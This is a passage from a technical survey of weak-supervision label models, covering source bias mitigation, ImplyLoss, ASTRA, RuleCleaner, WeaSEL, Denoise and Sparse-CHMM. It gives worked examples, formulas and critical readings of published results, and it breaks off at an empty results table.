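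### Sources that favor one group

*Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp and colleagues, 2023) studies sources that are more accurate for one known group of people than for another. In one example, a bank reviews loan applications with a credit-score threshold. The threshold may work well for most applicants but badly for immigrants, who have had less time to build a credit history.

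In their model, each source j has a center, the point at which it is most accurate, and its accuracy falls with the distance d between the input and that center:

odds that source j is right on x = exp( 2θⱼ / (1 + d(x, centerⱼ)) ).

With θ = 1.1, the source is right 90% of the time at the center, 75% at distance 1 and 60% at distance 4.5. If one group lies close to the center and another lies far away, the source is accurate for the first group and inaccurate for the second, even if it never uses group membership. Shin and colleagues prove that as a group moves farther from the center, the source's accuracy on it approaches 50%, no matter how fair the true labels are.

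Shin and colleagues found that accuracy fell with distance from a source's center on Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. One rule was right 90% to 100% of the time in one group but only 60% to 70% in the other. The comparison between groups is informative, but the decline with distance partly reflects how they chose the centers. For each source, they picked the point whose neighbors it labeled most accurately, so accuracy would tend to drop with distance from that point even if the differences were random. The model also allows only one center per source, which doesn't suit a rule that works well in two separate places.

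### Finding the worse-labeled group without labels

The correction runs the triplet method separately in each group, which doesn't require the centers and gives every source two estimated accuracies. If the two differ by more than a chosen threshold, the correction changes that source's votes in the group with the lower estimate. It treats each source separately, so it may change one source's votes for women and another's for men.

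This step works perfectly on the two-halves dataset, but only because the sources there err independently within each half. Suppose three sources err independently in group A and are right 80% of the time. In group B they are right only 60% of the time but share most of their mistakes, so any two of them agree on 80% of inputs. The triplet formula gives the correct accuracy of 80% for group A. For group B it gives √0.6 ≈ 0.77, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89%. The method would then replace the better votes in group A with votes from group B. Sources that share a bias about one group could produce this pattern.

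### Moving one group onto the other

Shin and colleagues assume that the worse-labeled group is a shifted or stretched copy of the better-labeled one. If the method can undo that change, it can look up how the source votes on the corresponding member of the better-labeled group. They estimate the change with optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible.

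The simplest version assumes a linear map that matches the two groups' averages and spreads. With a single feature, it is

new x = μ₀ + (σ₀/σ₁)(x − μ₁),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group to be moved, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those of the other group. Suppose immigrants have an average of 4 years of credit history with a standard deviation of 2, and other applicants have 12 with a standard deviation of 4. An immigrant with 6 years is one standard deviation above average, so the map moves this applicant to 16 years. The method finds the nearest non-immigrant to that point and copies the source's vote on that person. If the source approves people with at least 10 years, its vote changes from no to yes.

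A second version uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which matches each point to a weighted average of points in the other group and so doesn't require a linear map. A third skips transport and copies the vote from the nearest member of the other group. In all three, a standard label model with one accuracy per source combines the changed votes, and the end model trains on the resulting labels.

Because the copied votes come from the other group, a source then tends to vote yes about equally often in both groups. This is right for some sources, such as a rule in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, that votes "toxic" when it finds words like "black", "white" or "racist". The rule voted "toxic" 63 percentage points more often on comments annotated as being about Black people than on others, and linear transport cut the difference to 1.7 points. But the true rates can differ between groups.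 In the Adult dataset, 30% of men and 11% of women earn at least $50,000, so a source that votes yes equally often for both must make mistakes.

### What the theorem covers

Shin and colleagues prove a bound for the linear version. It concerns the gap between a source's accuracy on the better-labeled group and its accuracy on members of the other group after the move. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t) − 1/n₁, the gap is at most

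4θC √(τ r₁),

where C is a constant, n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes, and r₀ and r₁ measure how many directions each group's data spread in. The quantity τ is the largest of r₀/n₀, r₁/n₁, t/min(n₀, n₁) and t²/max(n₀, n₁)². The gap therefore shrinks with the square root of the smaller group's size, the same rate at which the triplet method learns accuracies.

The proof assumes that one group is a transformed copy of the other, with true labels that depend only on where a point was before the transformation. It also assumes that the group to move is known and that the source votes on the moved point itself. The algorithm instead estimates which group to move from agreement and copies the nearest neighbor's vote, and the bound doesn't include the error from either step. In a synthetic experiment that fits the assumptions, the groups' results became equal with only 100 samples, and accuracy kept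 improving as the sample grew.

### Accuracy and fairness on real data

The experiments use six datasets and two measures of fairness. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups in how often the end model predicts yes. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, counting only examples whose true label is yes. The table shows results in percent before and after correction with the Sinkhorn version.

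| Dataset and groups | Accuracy | F1 | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), by sex | 71.7 → 72.3 | 58.7 → 59.0 | 47.5 → 42.9 | 32.5 → 26.1 |
| Bank Marketing (buys a deposit), by age | 67.4 → 84.7 | 25.8 → 51.5 | 54.3 → 12.2 | 45.0 → 8.0 |
| CivilComments (toxicity), by mention of Black people | 85.4 → 88.2 | 22.3 → 4.7 | 56.0 → 2.8 | 54.6 → 2.6 |
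| HateXplain (toxicity), by mention of race | 58.4 → 61.2 | 59.0 → 68.7 | 17.0 → 7.2 | 13.3 → 3.7 |
| CelebA (gender in photos), by age | 86.6 → 87.2 | 87.9 → 88.5 | 30.8 → 30.6 | 19.3 → 18.4 |
| UTKFace (gender in photos), by ethnicity | 79.1 → 80.4 | 79.1 → 79.8 | 17.2 → 13.0 | 7.3 → 4.1 |

Accuracy rises and both gaps fall on every dataset, which is unusual because fairness methods typically reduce accuracy somewhat. HateXplain and Bank Marketing show large improvements on all four measures, and UTKFace shows small ones. Results on CelebA barely change, which Shin and colleagues attribute to its sources being pretrained models without heavy bias.

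The CivilComments result is not a success, though. Only about 10% of the comments are toxic, so a model that labels nothing toxic is right about 90% of the time and treats both groups identically. The drop in F1 from 22.3 to 4.7 means that the corrected model labels almost nothing toxic. Shin and colleagues attribute the drop to class imbalance.

The paper's headline figures, a 32% improvement in accuracy and an 82.5% reduction in the demographic parity gap, call for similar caution. Both match the linear version's results on Bank Marketing, where accuracy rose from 67.4% to 89.2% but F1 was only 30.4. About 89% of the clients did not buy the deposit, so always predicting no would be almost as accurate. Copying the nearest neighbor's vote without any transport gave a lower accuracy of 87.6% but an F1 of 55.0, above the 51.8 of a model trained on true labels.

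The best version varies by dataset. On Adult, linear transport lowered accuracy to 56.0% and raised the equal opportunity gap to 98.0%. Shin and colleagues suspect that the yes-or-no columns that encode categories distort the distances between people. When they rewrote each row as a few sentences and used BERT embeddings of the text, the Sinkhorn version reached 78.2% accuracy with no demographic parity gap, but F1 fell to 44.8.

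Source bias mitigation was also tested on benchmark datasets without known groups, using an automatic search to find two groups. On Tennis, F1 was 81.9 without transport and 57.5 with linear transport, while on Mushroom it was 79.0 without transport and 93.5 with Sinkhorn transport. Someone without gold labels has no reliable way to choose among these versions.

### More capacity or different votes

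Suppose a slicing function marks the weak half of the two-halves dataset, where each source is right 60% of the time. Slice-based learning would train an expert for that half on the label model's output, which is wrong there 35.2% of the time. The expert could be more accurate than these labels only if it can learn a pattern in the inputs despite the wrong labels.

Source bias mitigation would replace the votes in the weak half with votes from the strong half, which are right 90% of the time about the neighbor's label. How much this helps depends on m, the chance that the neighbor has the same true label as the original input. If the sources' errors are unrelated to such mismatches, the copied votes have

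a = 0.8 · (2m − 1).

When m = 80%, a copied vote is right 74% of the time, up from 60%, and the majority of three is right 78% of the time, up from 65%. When m is below about 66%, the majority label is right less often than before.

A more direct option would be to use each group's triplet estimates in Bayes' rule, with different accuracies in each half. The majority label would still be right at most 65% of the time in the weak half, but the probabilities would be correct. Source bias mitigation computes these estimates but uses them only to decide which votes to replace.

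The label model's probabilities can therefore be badly wrong. If all three sources copy their votes from the same neighbors, they agree as often in the weak half as in the strong one, whatever the value of m. When all three agree, the label model would give their shared vote a probability of 99.9%, but with m = 80% that vote would be right only 80% of the time. Shin and colleagues expect the label model to give less weight to sources that transport has made worse. This can happen when only some sources have copied votes, because those sources then disagree with the rest. When all of them have copied votes, the problem can't be detected from the votes, but a few dozen gold labels from the weak half would reveal it.

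## Learning a rule's scope from a few labeled examples: ImplyLoss and ASTRA

ImplyLoss and ASTRA use a small set of labeled examples, often fewer than a hundred, to learn which inputs a rule works on, so nobody has to define subsets of the data in advance. Each method trains a neural network that takes an input and a rule and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how much to trust the rule's vote on that input.

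### The example behind each rule

People often write a rule right after labeling an example. Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues built ImplyLoss around this habit in *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars* (2020). In their example, an annotator labels the review "I highly recommend this modest priced cellular phone" as positive, then writes a rule that votes positive on any text containing "highly recommend". The review is the rule's exemplar. The rule is too broad, because it also votes positive on "I would highly recommend this phone if it weren't for their poor service".

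ImplyLoss assumes that a rule is always right in some neighborhood of its exemplar and errs only by generalizing beyond it. For each rule j and each input x on which it votes, a hidden variable rⱼ is 1 if x lies inside that neighborhood and 0 otherwise. When rⱼ is 0, the model treats the vote as an abstention. A classifier estimates the label from the input's embedding. A second network, the rule network, uses the embedding and the rule's identity to estimate gⱼ(x), the probability that rⱼ = 1.

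The two networks train together on one loss:

loss = G + S + γI.

- G is the classifier's ordinary loss on the gold set, the sum of −log P(correct label | x).
- S trains the rule network on the gold set. It adds −log gⱼ(x) when x is the exemplar of rule j, and −log(1 − gⱼ(x)) when rule j votes for the wrong label on x. Where the rule's vote is right, a milder term pulls gⱼ(x) toward 1.
- I connects the networks on unlabeled inputs. For each vote it adds −log(1 − gⱼ(x)(1 − cⱼ(x))), where cⱼ(x) is the classifier's probability for the label that rule j votes for.

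The constant γ sets the weight of the last part. The product gⱼ(1 − cⱼ) is large only when the rule network assigns a high probability that the rule applies and the classifier assigns a low probability to the rule's label.

Suppose the review about poor service is unlabeled, with g = 0.9 and c = 0.2. Its contribution to I is −log(1 − 0.9 · 0.8) = 1.27. Training can lower this to 0.08 by narrowing the rule until g = 0.1, or to 0.09 by making the classifier accept the wrong label with c = 0.9. These values are almost equal, so the term I barely favors one solution over the other.

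A similar review in the gold set, labeled negative, favors lowering g. If g is 0.9 there too, S contributes 2.3, but at g = 0.1 it contributes only 0.11. G also pushes c down. Because both networks work from embeddings, the correction carries over to the unlabeled review. Once g is low, I barely changes with c, so the rule's vote hardly affects the classifier. The exemplars keep g from falling to 0 everywhere, which would make I zero.

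### What ImplyLoss gained

Awasthi and colleagues tested the method on five tasks: sorting questions into six types, tagging words in restaurant searches, detecting spam in text messages and in YouTube comments, and predicting income from census records. Each gold set had 68 to 100 examples, except the one for the restaurant task, which had 200 sentences. Writing the 68 question rules took 90 minutes. The rules covered 95% of the unlabeled questions, but only 63.8% of their votes were right.

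ImplyLoss classified 84.6% of the questions correctly. A classifier trained on the gold labels alone reached 72.9%, and one also trained on labels from Snorkel, which gives each rule a single weight, reached 72.2%. On the other four tasks, ImplyLoss beat the Snorkel version by only 0.5 to 0.8 points. No ablation holds gⱼ constant for each rule, so the comparison with the Snorkel version is the closest available test of what input-dependent trust adds. The choice of loss also matters. Posterior regularization, an older method that Awasthi and colleagues adapted to train the same two networks, did worse than the classifier trained on gold labels alone on four of the five tasks.

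The rule network learned something about scope. When Awasthi and colleagues dropped the votes it rejected, the precision of the question rules on test data rose from 64% to 98%, which implies that the network rejected at least 35% of all votes.

Removing the exemplars' term from the loss had little effect. Accuracy on the questions fell by 0.7 points, and the score on text messages rose by 0.3. This ablation doesn't remove all of the exemplars' influence, because they stay in the gold set and the milder term can still pull g toward 1 on them.

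ImplyLoss's performance depends more on where the rules come from. In *Learning to Robustly Aggregate Labeling Functions for Semi-supervised Data Programming*, Maheshwari, Killamsetty and colleagues (2021) tested it with rules that a program had generated from the gold set. It scored below a classifier trained on the gold labels alone in 7 of 12 settings. Such rules add little information to the gold labels, whereas a person who writes a rule for the phrase "highly recommend" adds knowledge of the language.

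### ASTRA's student and teacher

Karamanolakis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Training with Weak Supervision*, designed ASTRA for sparse rules. In their six datasets, an average of 40% of inputs got no vote at all and 66% got fewer than two, which leaves little agreement to learn from. ASTRA therefore adds a source that votes on everything, a classifier called the student. Training goes as follows:

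1. Train the student on the gold set.
2. Train the teacher, a network that weights the rules and the student on each input.
3. Use the teacher to label all the unlabeled inputs.
4. Retrain the student on these labels, then on the gold set, and return to step 2 until performance stops improving.

The teacher computes the weight of rule j on input x by attention:

aⱼ(x) = σ( f(h(x)) · eⱼ ).

Here h(x) is the student's internal vector for the input, f is a small network, eⱼ is a learned vector for the rule, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The student's own weight, a_S, comes from the same formula. If k rules vote on x, the teacher's label is the average

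q = ( Σ aⱼqⱼ + a_S p + a_u u ) / (k + 1).

Each qⱼ puts all its probability on the label that rule j votes for, p is the student's prediction, and u gives every class the same probability. The last weight is whatever trust the sources did not receive:

a_u = k + 1 − Σ aⱼ − a_S.

If every source gets a weight of 1, a_u is 0 and the teacher takes an unweighted average of the votes. If every source gets a weight of 0, the teacher's label is uniform over the classes.

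The question "What is the percentage of water content in the human body?" from the experiments came close to that second case. The student and two of the three rules that voted were wrong, and each got a weight of 0. The third rule correctly voted for "numeric" but got a weight of only 0.2. That leaves a_u = 3.8 out of 4, so "numeric" has a probability of about 21% and each of the other five classes about 16%. The teacher's first choice is right, but a label this uncertain has little influence on the student.

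The weight of a single rule can also change from one input to another. For example, one rule votes for "description" on any question containing "what". The teacher gave it a weight of 1 on "What is an atom?" and 0 on "What currency do they use in Brazil?"

The teacher's loss has a gold term and an entropy term:

loss = −Σ log q(correct label) − Σ Σ q log q.

The gold term uses the gold set and lowers the weight of sources that vote for the wrong label there. The entropy term uses the unlabeled inputs and is smallest when the teacher's labels are confident, so it favors high weights for sources that agree. When two sources agree and a third does not, weights of 1, 1 and 0 minimize the entropy term.

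### What ASTRA gained

The table gives accuracy for the question, YouTube and census datasets, and F1 for the rest. Spouses is the married-couples task from the slice-based learning experiments. Self-training uses the student without any rules.

| Task | Gold labels | Gold only | Snorkel + gold | Self-training | ImplyLoss | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 68 | 66.5 | 65.3 | 71.1 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
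| Text messages | 69 | 93.3 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 92.2 | 95.3 |
| YouTube | 100 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 92.5 | 93.6 | 95.3 |
| Census | 83 | 75.8 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 80.5 | 83.1 |
| Restaurants (words) | 1,842 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 72.3 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Spouses | 100 | 47.9 | 49.2 | 51.4 | 49.8 | 62.3 |

ASTRA averages 82.2, compared with 77.9 for ImplyLoss, 76.8 for self-training and 76.2 for Snorkel with gold labels. Self-training alone does slightly better than Snorkel, so part of ASTRA's lead probably comes from its student model rather than from better weights on the rules.

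No ablation isolates the per-example weights here either. The closest one removes the student from the teacher's sources, so the teacher weights only rules. This version was better than Snorkel plus gold labels by 10.0 points on the questions, 4.0 on the census and 1.1 on text messages, but worse by 2.1 on YouTube and 3.7 on restaurants. Per-example weights seem to help a lot on some rule sets and not at all on others.

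Another ablation lowered accuracy on the questions from 80.3% to 74.1%, but Karamanolakis and colleagues describe it inconsistently. In the main text, they attribute its average result to leaving the gold labels out of the student's training, but in the appendix they attribute it to leaving those labels out of the teacher's loss.

Both papers also tuned their methods on validation sets that were often much larger than the gold sets, for example 500 labeled questions for validation against 68 gold ones. Neither paper compares its method with a model trained directly on the validation labels, which is how *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) tests usefulness. *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) retested ASTRA with 20 gold labels per class and a validation set of the same size. ASTRA's F1 averaged 76.8 over six datasets, compared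 with 74.5 for Snorkel and 68.0 for gold labels alone. Spending the effort on 100 more gold labels instead of rules gave 76.1.

### Rewriting the rules

*Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* presents RuleCleaner, a recent method that uses gold labels to change the rules themselves. It first finds the fewest changes to the rules' votes on the gold examples that would make each rule, and the votes on each example, accurate enough. It then adds conditions to the rules so that their votes change accordingly. For example, a rule that votes positive on reviews containing "star" gets an exception for reviews that also contain "one".

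With at most 150 gold labels, this raised accuracy on eight of nine datasets. The size of the gain depended on the label model:

| Label model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MeTaL, a successor to data programming | 53.8% | 69.3% |
| Dawid-Skene | 56.6% | 67.2% |
| Triplet method | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Majority vote | 68.5% | 69.0% |

Before the repair, a majority vote beat all three label models. Afterwards, all four methods were within about two points of each other, so the repair mostly removed the damage from bad accuracy estimates.

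Collecting the 150 gold examples requires labeling more than 150 inputs, because half of the examples were ones that the label model had gotten wrong. If it errs on 30% of inputs, finding 75 errors takes about 250 labels. The repaired rules can also get complicated. On a news dataset, 40 gold examples produced rules whose decision trees averaged 28 nodes, which looks more like memorizing the examples than finding the limits of a rule.

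In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use confidence to limit the scope of some of their sources. These sources are small classifiers that abstain when their confidence is below a threshold. The researchers use the gold set to choose the threshold that best balances precision against coverage. This works only where a source's confidence tracks its accuracy. The gold set also includes the classifiers' training examples, so the measured precision is probably too high.

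### What gold labels add

In the two-halves dataset, gold labels can show that the sources' accuracies vary, which the three sources' votes alone can't. With 30 gold labels from each half, a source's accuracies of 90% on one half and 60% on the other would differ by almost three standard errors. Gold labels also reveal errors that all sources share.

When rules are poor, even their average accuracy is hard to learn from votes alone. Maheshwari and colleagues added gold labels to the loss of a label model that had used only votes. A rule's weight still did not depend on the input, but F1 rose from 62.5 to 84.6 on YouTube comments and from 14.1 to 38.0 on questions.

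The most informative gold labels are those that contradict the sources. *Weaker Than You Think* trained models on weak labels and then on gold ones, varying how often the gold labels matched the weak ones. Performance was best when about half matched and fell substantially when more than 70% did. A random gold set will therefore help least when the sources are usually right, though that is also when it is least needed.

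### Where the gold set does not reach

A gold set of this size provides very little evidence about any single rule. In the question task, an average of 1.8 rules vote on each input, so the 68 rules cast about 120 votes on the 68 gold questions. Each rule's vote on its own exemplar is correct by construction, which leaves at most about 50 wrong votes, fewer than one per rule. The rule network therefore has to learn the limits of most rules from the mistakes of other rules on similar questions.

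On inputs far from any gold example, ImplyLoss can either narrow a rule's scope to exclude them or make the classifier accept the rule's label, and the loss is about equally low either way. Overlapping rules help somewhat, because when two rules vote for different labels on the same input, the loss can be near zero only if the model treats at least one of them as unreliable there. The loss doesn't determine which one.

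ASTRA's entropy term more clearly favors one set of weights, which can be the wrong set. Suppose the three sources and the student all agree on an input in the weak half of the two-halves dataset. Weights of 1 give the label a probability of 100% and an entropy of zero, although the sources' shared vote is right only 77% of the time there. Weights of 0.54 would give the correct 77%, with the remaining weight going to the uniform label. The teacher can produce this answer, but only gold labels from the weak half, or from similar inputs, would train it to do so. Networks trained without gold labels lack this correction for all inputs.

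RuleCleaner changes a rule's vote only on inputs that meet a condition it added. An overbroad rule therefore stays overbroad wherever the gold set contains no counterexample, but anyone can see the exceptions by reading the repaired rule.

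## Networks that weight each source on each example: WeaSEL and related models

WeaSEL also trains a network to weight the sources on each input, but it uses no gold labels in training. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *End-to-End Weak Supervision*, train this network and the end model together to minimize the disagreement between them. Socratic learning instead used disagreement between the label model and the end model to find where sources fail.

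### Training two networks to agree

The first network, the encoder, reads the input's features x and the votes λ and computes a score e for each source. A softmax turns the scores into weights:

θ(λ, x) = τ₂ · softmax( e(λ, x) · τ₁ ).

With m sources, τ₂ is √m, so the weights are positive and add up to √m. The constant τ₁ controls how evenly they are spread, and as it approaches 0, the weights become equal. For each class, the model adds up the weights of the sources that vote for it. A second softmax turns these sums into a probabilistic label.

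Suppose source 1 votes spam on a comment and sources 2 and 3 vote ham. With τ₁ = 1 and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first softmax gives shares of 79%, 11% and 11%. Multiplying these by √3 gives weights of 1.36, 0.18 and 0.18. The total weight is 1.36 for spam and 0.37 for ham, so the probability of spam is e^1.36 / (e^1.36 + e^0.37) = 73%. With equal scores it would be 36%.

The end model takes only the features as input. Suppose it gives the same comment a 90% probability of spam. The loss contains no true labels, and each network is trained with the other's output as a fixed target. Training therefore lowers the end model's prediction toward the encoder's 73% and raises the encoder's label toward 90% by moving more weight to source 1.

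This can still improve the labels because training starts from a reasonable guess. The untrained encoder gives all sources similar weights, so its labels resemble a majority vote. The end model learns patterns that hold across many inputs and may correct isolated errors. The encoder then learns which inputs each source tends to label the same way as the end model. When Rühling Cachay and colleagues left the encoder untrained and trained only the end model, F1 was 2 to 6 points lower on every task.

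### Why the label has to be a weighted vote

If the encoder could output a label directly, the two networks could agree perfectly by labeling every comment as spam. A weighted vote with positive weights limits this, because a comment with only ham votes always gets a label that leans toward ham. But when at least one source votes spam, the encoder can still give almost all the weight to that source.

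When Rühling Cachay and colleagues allowed negative weights, F1 fell from between 77 and 87 to between 67 and 72. A model that always predicts "positive" scores 67 on a balanced dataset. F1 was also 6 to 7 points lower on all four tasks they tested when they did not treat the other network's output as fixed.

Even the standard version can collapse if it trains for too long, so Rühling Cachay and colleagues advise stopping early, based on performance on a small labeled validation set. WeaSEL doesn't train on gold labels, but its published results depend on them, because they used validation sets of 250 to 2,811 labeled examples to decide when to stop training and to choose settings such as the learning rate.

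For people without a validation set, they suggest a τ₁ of at most 1/3, which forces the label to depend on several votes. This prevented collapse on all their datasets, with what they call a small loss in performance. In their ablation, a τ₁ of 1/4 lowered F1 by 0.3 to 3.4 points, and on one movie-review task it gave an F1 of 73.9, slightly below the 74.1 from majority vote. When Zhang, Song and Ratner ran WeaSEL with default settings and no validation set in *Leveraging Instance Features for Label Aggregation in Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022), it scored an F1 of zero on four of eleven datasets.

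### Weights that only rank the sources

Because the weights always add up to √m, they measure each source's reliability relative to the others on an input, not its probability of being right. No set of weights can mark all the sources as unreliable. In the two-halves dataset, three agreeing votes are right 99.9% of the time in the first half and 77% in the second. WeaSEL gives such votes a total weight of √3 and a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.73) = 85% in both halves, however the encoder divides the weight.

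The encoder can lower its confidence in a unanimous vote only by giving weight to sources that abstain. If two sources vote spam and the third abstains, the probability of spam can be anywhere from 50% to 85%. Weighting abstaining sources is often enough for keyword rules, since most of them abstain on any given text, but it doesn't help when every source votes on every example. ASTRA avoids the problem because its source weights have no fixed total.

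In the two-halves dataset, all three sources are equally accurate within each half, so there is also little basis for ranking one above another. WeaSEL suits the variant in which source 1 is more accurate in one half and source 2 in the other.

Rühling Cachay and colleagues also tried weights without a fixed total, each between 0 and √m. This changed F1 by −1.3 to +0.7 points on the real datasets but was much less robust in synthetic tests. This version could give every source a low weight, but it would still learn from the end model's confidence, which can be wrong.

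Estimating the probability that a source is right requires a different signal. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) estimates this probability for a language model's labels, separately for each class in each cluster of similar items and without gold labels. Its method, CANE, checks how often the language model gives an item's neighbors the same label as the item. On PubMed, a network of linked medical papers, CANE recovered the true accuracy of about 88%. An estimate based on how concentrated the labels were within each cluster was about 37 points too low, because many clusters contained several true classes. Neighbor agreement overestimates accuracy when the language model makes the same mistake on an item and all its neighbors.

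### Five text tasks

The table shows the end model's F1 on test data. Besides Spouses, the tasks are to tell professors from teachers by their biographies and to classify movie and product reviews as positive or negative. The last column shows the F1 of the same end model when trained on the true labels.

| Task | Sources | Majority vote | Snorkel | WeaSEL | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
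| Spouses | 9 | 40.7 | 48.8 | 52.0 | – |
| Professor or teacher | 99 | 85.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 90.7 |
| Movie reviews | 136 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Movie reviews | 12 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 86.7 |
| Product reviews | 175 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 86.6 | 92.9 |

WeaSEL has the best score on four of the five tasks and is 0.1 points behind on the other. The paper's headline gain of 6.1 points is over Snorkel on product reviews, where Snorkel does worse than a majority vote. WeaSEL beats the majority vote on that task by 2.4 points. Training the end model on only the task's 500 validation labels gives 84.2, the same as the majority vote. On the other tasks, however, training on only the validation labels does much worse than WeaSEL.

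On LabelMe, a set of photos labeled by 59 crowd workers, WeaSEL was right 82.5% of the time and Snorkel 82.9%. With a loss function designed for crowdsourcing, WeaSEL reached 86.4% and Snorkel 85.2%, so the loss function mattered more than the label model.

### Copies of bad sources

Rühling Cachay and colleagues also tested what happens when bad sources outnumber good ones. In one experiment on the biographies, one source always gave the true label and another guessed at random. They added up to 2,000 copies of the random source. WeaSEL's end model did almost as well as one trained on the true labels, while Snorkel and the triplet methods did no better than chance. The copies always agree with one another, so the triplet formula gives any three of them an accuracy of 100%.

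WeaSEL probably succeeds here because the end model can't learn to predict random guesses from the text. The two networks can agree across many biographies only by following the correct source. When the random sources were independent of one another, WeaSEL worked with up to ten of them and got worse beyond that, while the older methods failed with three.

Real sources, like the Hausa word lists, make mistakes that are easier to predict. In a second experiment, which comes closer to this case, Rühling Cachay and colleagues took a rule that votes positive on movie reviews containing "excellent" and made it vote negative on all the others. They added up to ten copies of this source to the original 12. WeaSEL's F1 held steady while the other methods' scores dropped quickly, even though an end model could easily have learned to imitate the copies. The labeled validation set may have helped, because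 it determined when training stopped.

### How much the input adds

One ablation hid the input's features from the encoder, leaving it only the votes. Rühling Cachay and colleagues put the cost at no more than 1.2 F1 points, though their results include a drop of 1.4:

| Task | Votes and features | Votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Professor or teacher | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Movie reviews, 136 sources | 82.1 | 82.1 |
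| Movie reviews, 12 sources | 77.3 | 75.9 |
| Product reviews | 86.6 | 86.6 |

On two tasks, WeaSEL keeps all of its advantage over a majority vote when the encoder isn't given the input. Some of that advantage may come from training the two models together. *REALM* (2026), which learns each annotator's reliability while fine-tuning a language model on their labels, also beat the usual approach of combining the labels first. It attributes errors to annotators, not to individual examples.

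The votes-only encoder can still weight a source differently for different patterns of votes, so this ablation doesn't compare WeaSEL with a model that uses fixed weights. *Generative Modeling Helps Weak Supervision (and Vice Versa)* (Boecking, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up for images, does make that comparison. It combines a WeaSEL-style label model with a network that learns both to generate images and to sort images into groups, and training rewards the label model for matching those groups. One version of the label model learns a single weight per source, and the other computes the weights from each image.

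Without a validation set, the per-image weights gave more accurate labels on seven of eight datasets. The changes in accuracy ranged from −1.8 to +5.4 points and averaged +1.8. Accuracy fell only on DomainNet, where only four sources vote and none abstains.

These gains don't all come from learning where sources fail. In the CIFAR10-A dataset, the sources are simulated. Each can vote for only one class, and its errors are random, so it does no worse on one kind of image than another. Per-image weights still raised accuracy from 85.0% to 87.4%, probably because the network partly classifies the image itself and gives more weight to the source for that class. A high weight can therefore reflect the network's own prediction, which is useful for labeling but is weak evidence about the source.

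### Denoise: weights per document, averaged over the dataset

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues group WeaSEL with Denoise, an earlier method that Ren, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Denoising Multi-Source Weak Supervision for Neural Text Classification*. Denoise also trains a weighting network alongside a classifier. For each document, the weighting network uses attention to divide a total weight of 1 among the sources. But Denoise averages each source's weights over all the documents before producing the labels that train both models, so those labels use a single weight per source. The document-specific weights affect only the weighting network's own predictions.

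In an example from Ren and colleagues, a restaurant review complains about greasy calamari and "an awful dining experience" but praises the friendly staff. Rules for "pleased" and "friendly" vote positive, and a rule for "awful" votes negative. Their learned weights are 0.107, 0.107 and 0.248, so the negative total is larger, at 0.248 to 0.215. The remaining 54% of the weight went to sources that abstained. A softmax turns the two totals into probabilities, and "negative" gets only 51%.

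With two classes, the weighting network's confidence can't exceed 73%, because its weights add up to at most 1. When its prediction for a new text differs from the classifier's, Denoise uses the more confident of the two, which will usually be the classifier's.

Denoise averaged 86.5% accuracy on five datasets. Removing the weighting network and training on majority-vote labels lowered this to 82.9%, and removing the classifier lowered it to 74.9%. The classifier contributes more because it can label documents that no rule votes on. Ren and colleagues did not compare document-specific weights with fixed ones.

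### Sparse-CHMM: reliability for each sentence

Named-entity recognition finds the names of people, places, diseases and so on in text, and it requires a label for every word. In a sentence about Rockefeller Center, one source might tag "Rockefeller" as a person while another tags both words as a place. The order of the labels helps settle such conflicts, because a word can be labeled as the second word of a place name only if the word before it is labeled as the first.

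A hidden Markov model uses this order by treating the true labels as a hidden sequence. Its transition probabilities describe how likely each label is to follow another, and its emission probabilities describe how likely a source is to vote for label j when the true label is i. Like Dawid and Skene's procedure, training searches for the parameter values that make the observed votes most probable, so it does not depend on agreement with an end model.

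A standard hidden Markov model uses the same transition and emission probabilities for every word. *BERTifying the Hidden Markov Model for Multi-Source Weakly Supervised Named Entity Recognition* (Li, Shetty and colleagues, 2021) introduces CHMM, which computes both separately for each word from its BERT embedding. This requires a large network that is hard to train.

Li, Song and Zhang (2022) introduce its successor, Sparse-CHMM, in *Sparse Conditional Hidden Markov Model for Weakly Supervised Named Entity Recognition*. It still computes transitions for each word, but it estimates the sources' behavior only once per sentence, on the grounds that this varies much less from word to word. For each source and label, it predicts a reliability score, the probability that the source votes for the label when that label is correct. It uses fixed formulas for most of the probabilities of wrong votes.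 A later training stage uses disagreements between sources to estimate how likely specific mistakes are, such as tagging organizations as places.

This kind of reliability differs from a source's accuracy on the examples where it votes. For instance, one source for disease names is right 97% of the time when it marks a phrase but finds only 36% of the diseases, so it would have high accuracy but low reliability.

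Sparse-CHMM also uses a softmax across the sources, so that training can't end up ignoring all of them. Li and colleagues point out that the scores then come from a "fixed-size pool", so several sources can't all be rated highly reliable. They rescale the scores to loosen this limit. With their settings for the news dataset CoNLL 2003, two sources that split the pool equally each score 0.69 instead of 0.5, and if all sixteen split it equally, each scores 0.18 instead of 0.06. The best source can never score below 0.18, so the model still can't treat every source as useless.

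The ablations support keeping the pool. Removing the softmax lowered F1 by 8.7 points on CoNLL 2003 and by 11.7 on OntoNotes, a large dataset with 18 entity types. Keeping the softmax but removing the rescaling lowered F1 by 12.9 points on CoNLL 2003 and made training fail on a dataset of disease names.

### What varying reliability contributes

The next table shows test F1. In the last column, CHMM uses each source's true average error rates, which are computed from gold labels and are the same for every sentence.

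| Dataset | Majority vote | Standard hidden Markov model | CHMM | Sparse-CHMM | CHMM with true average error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
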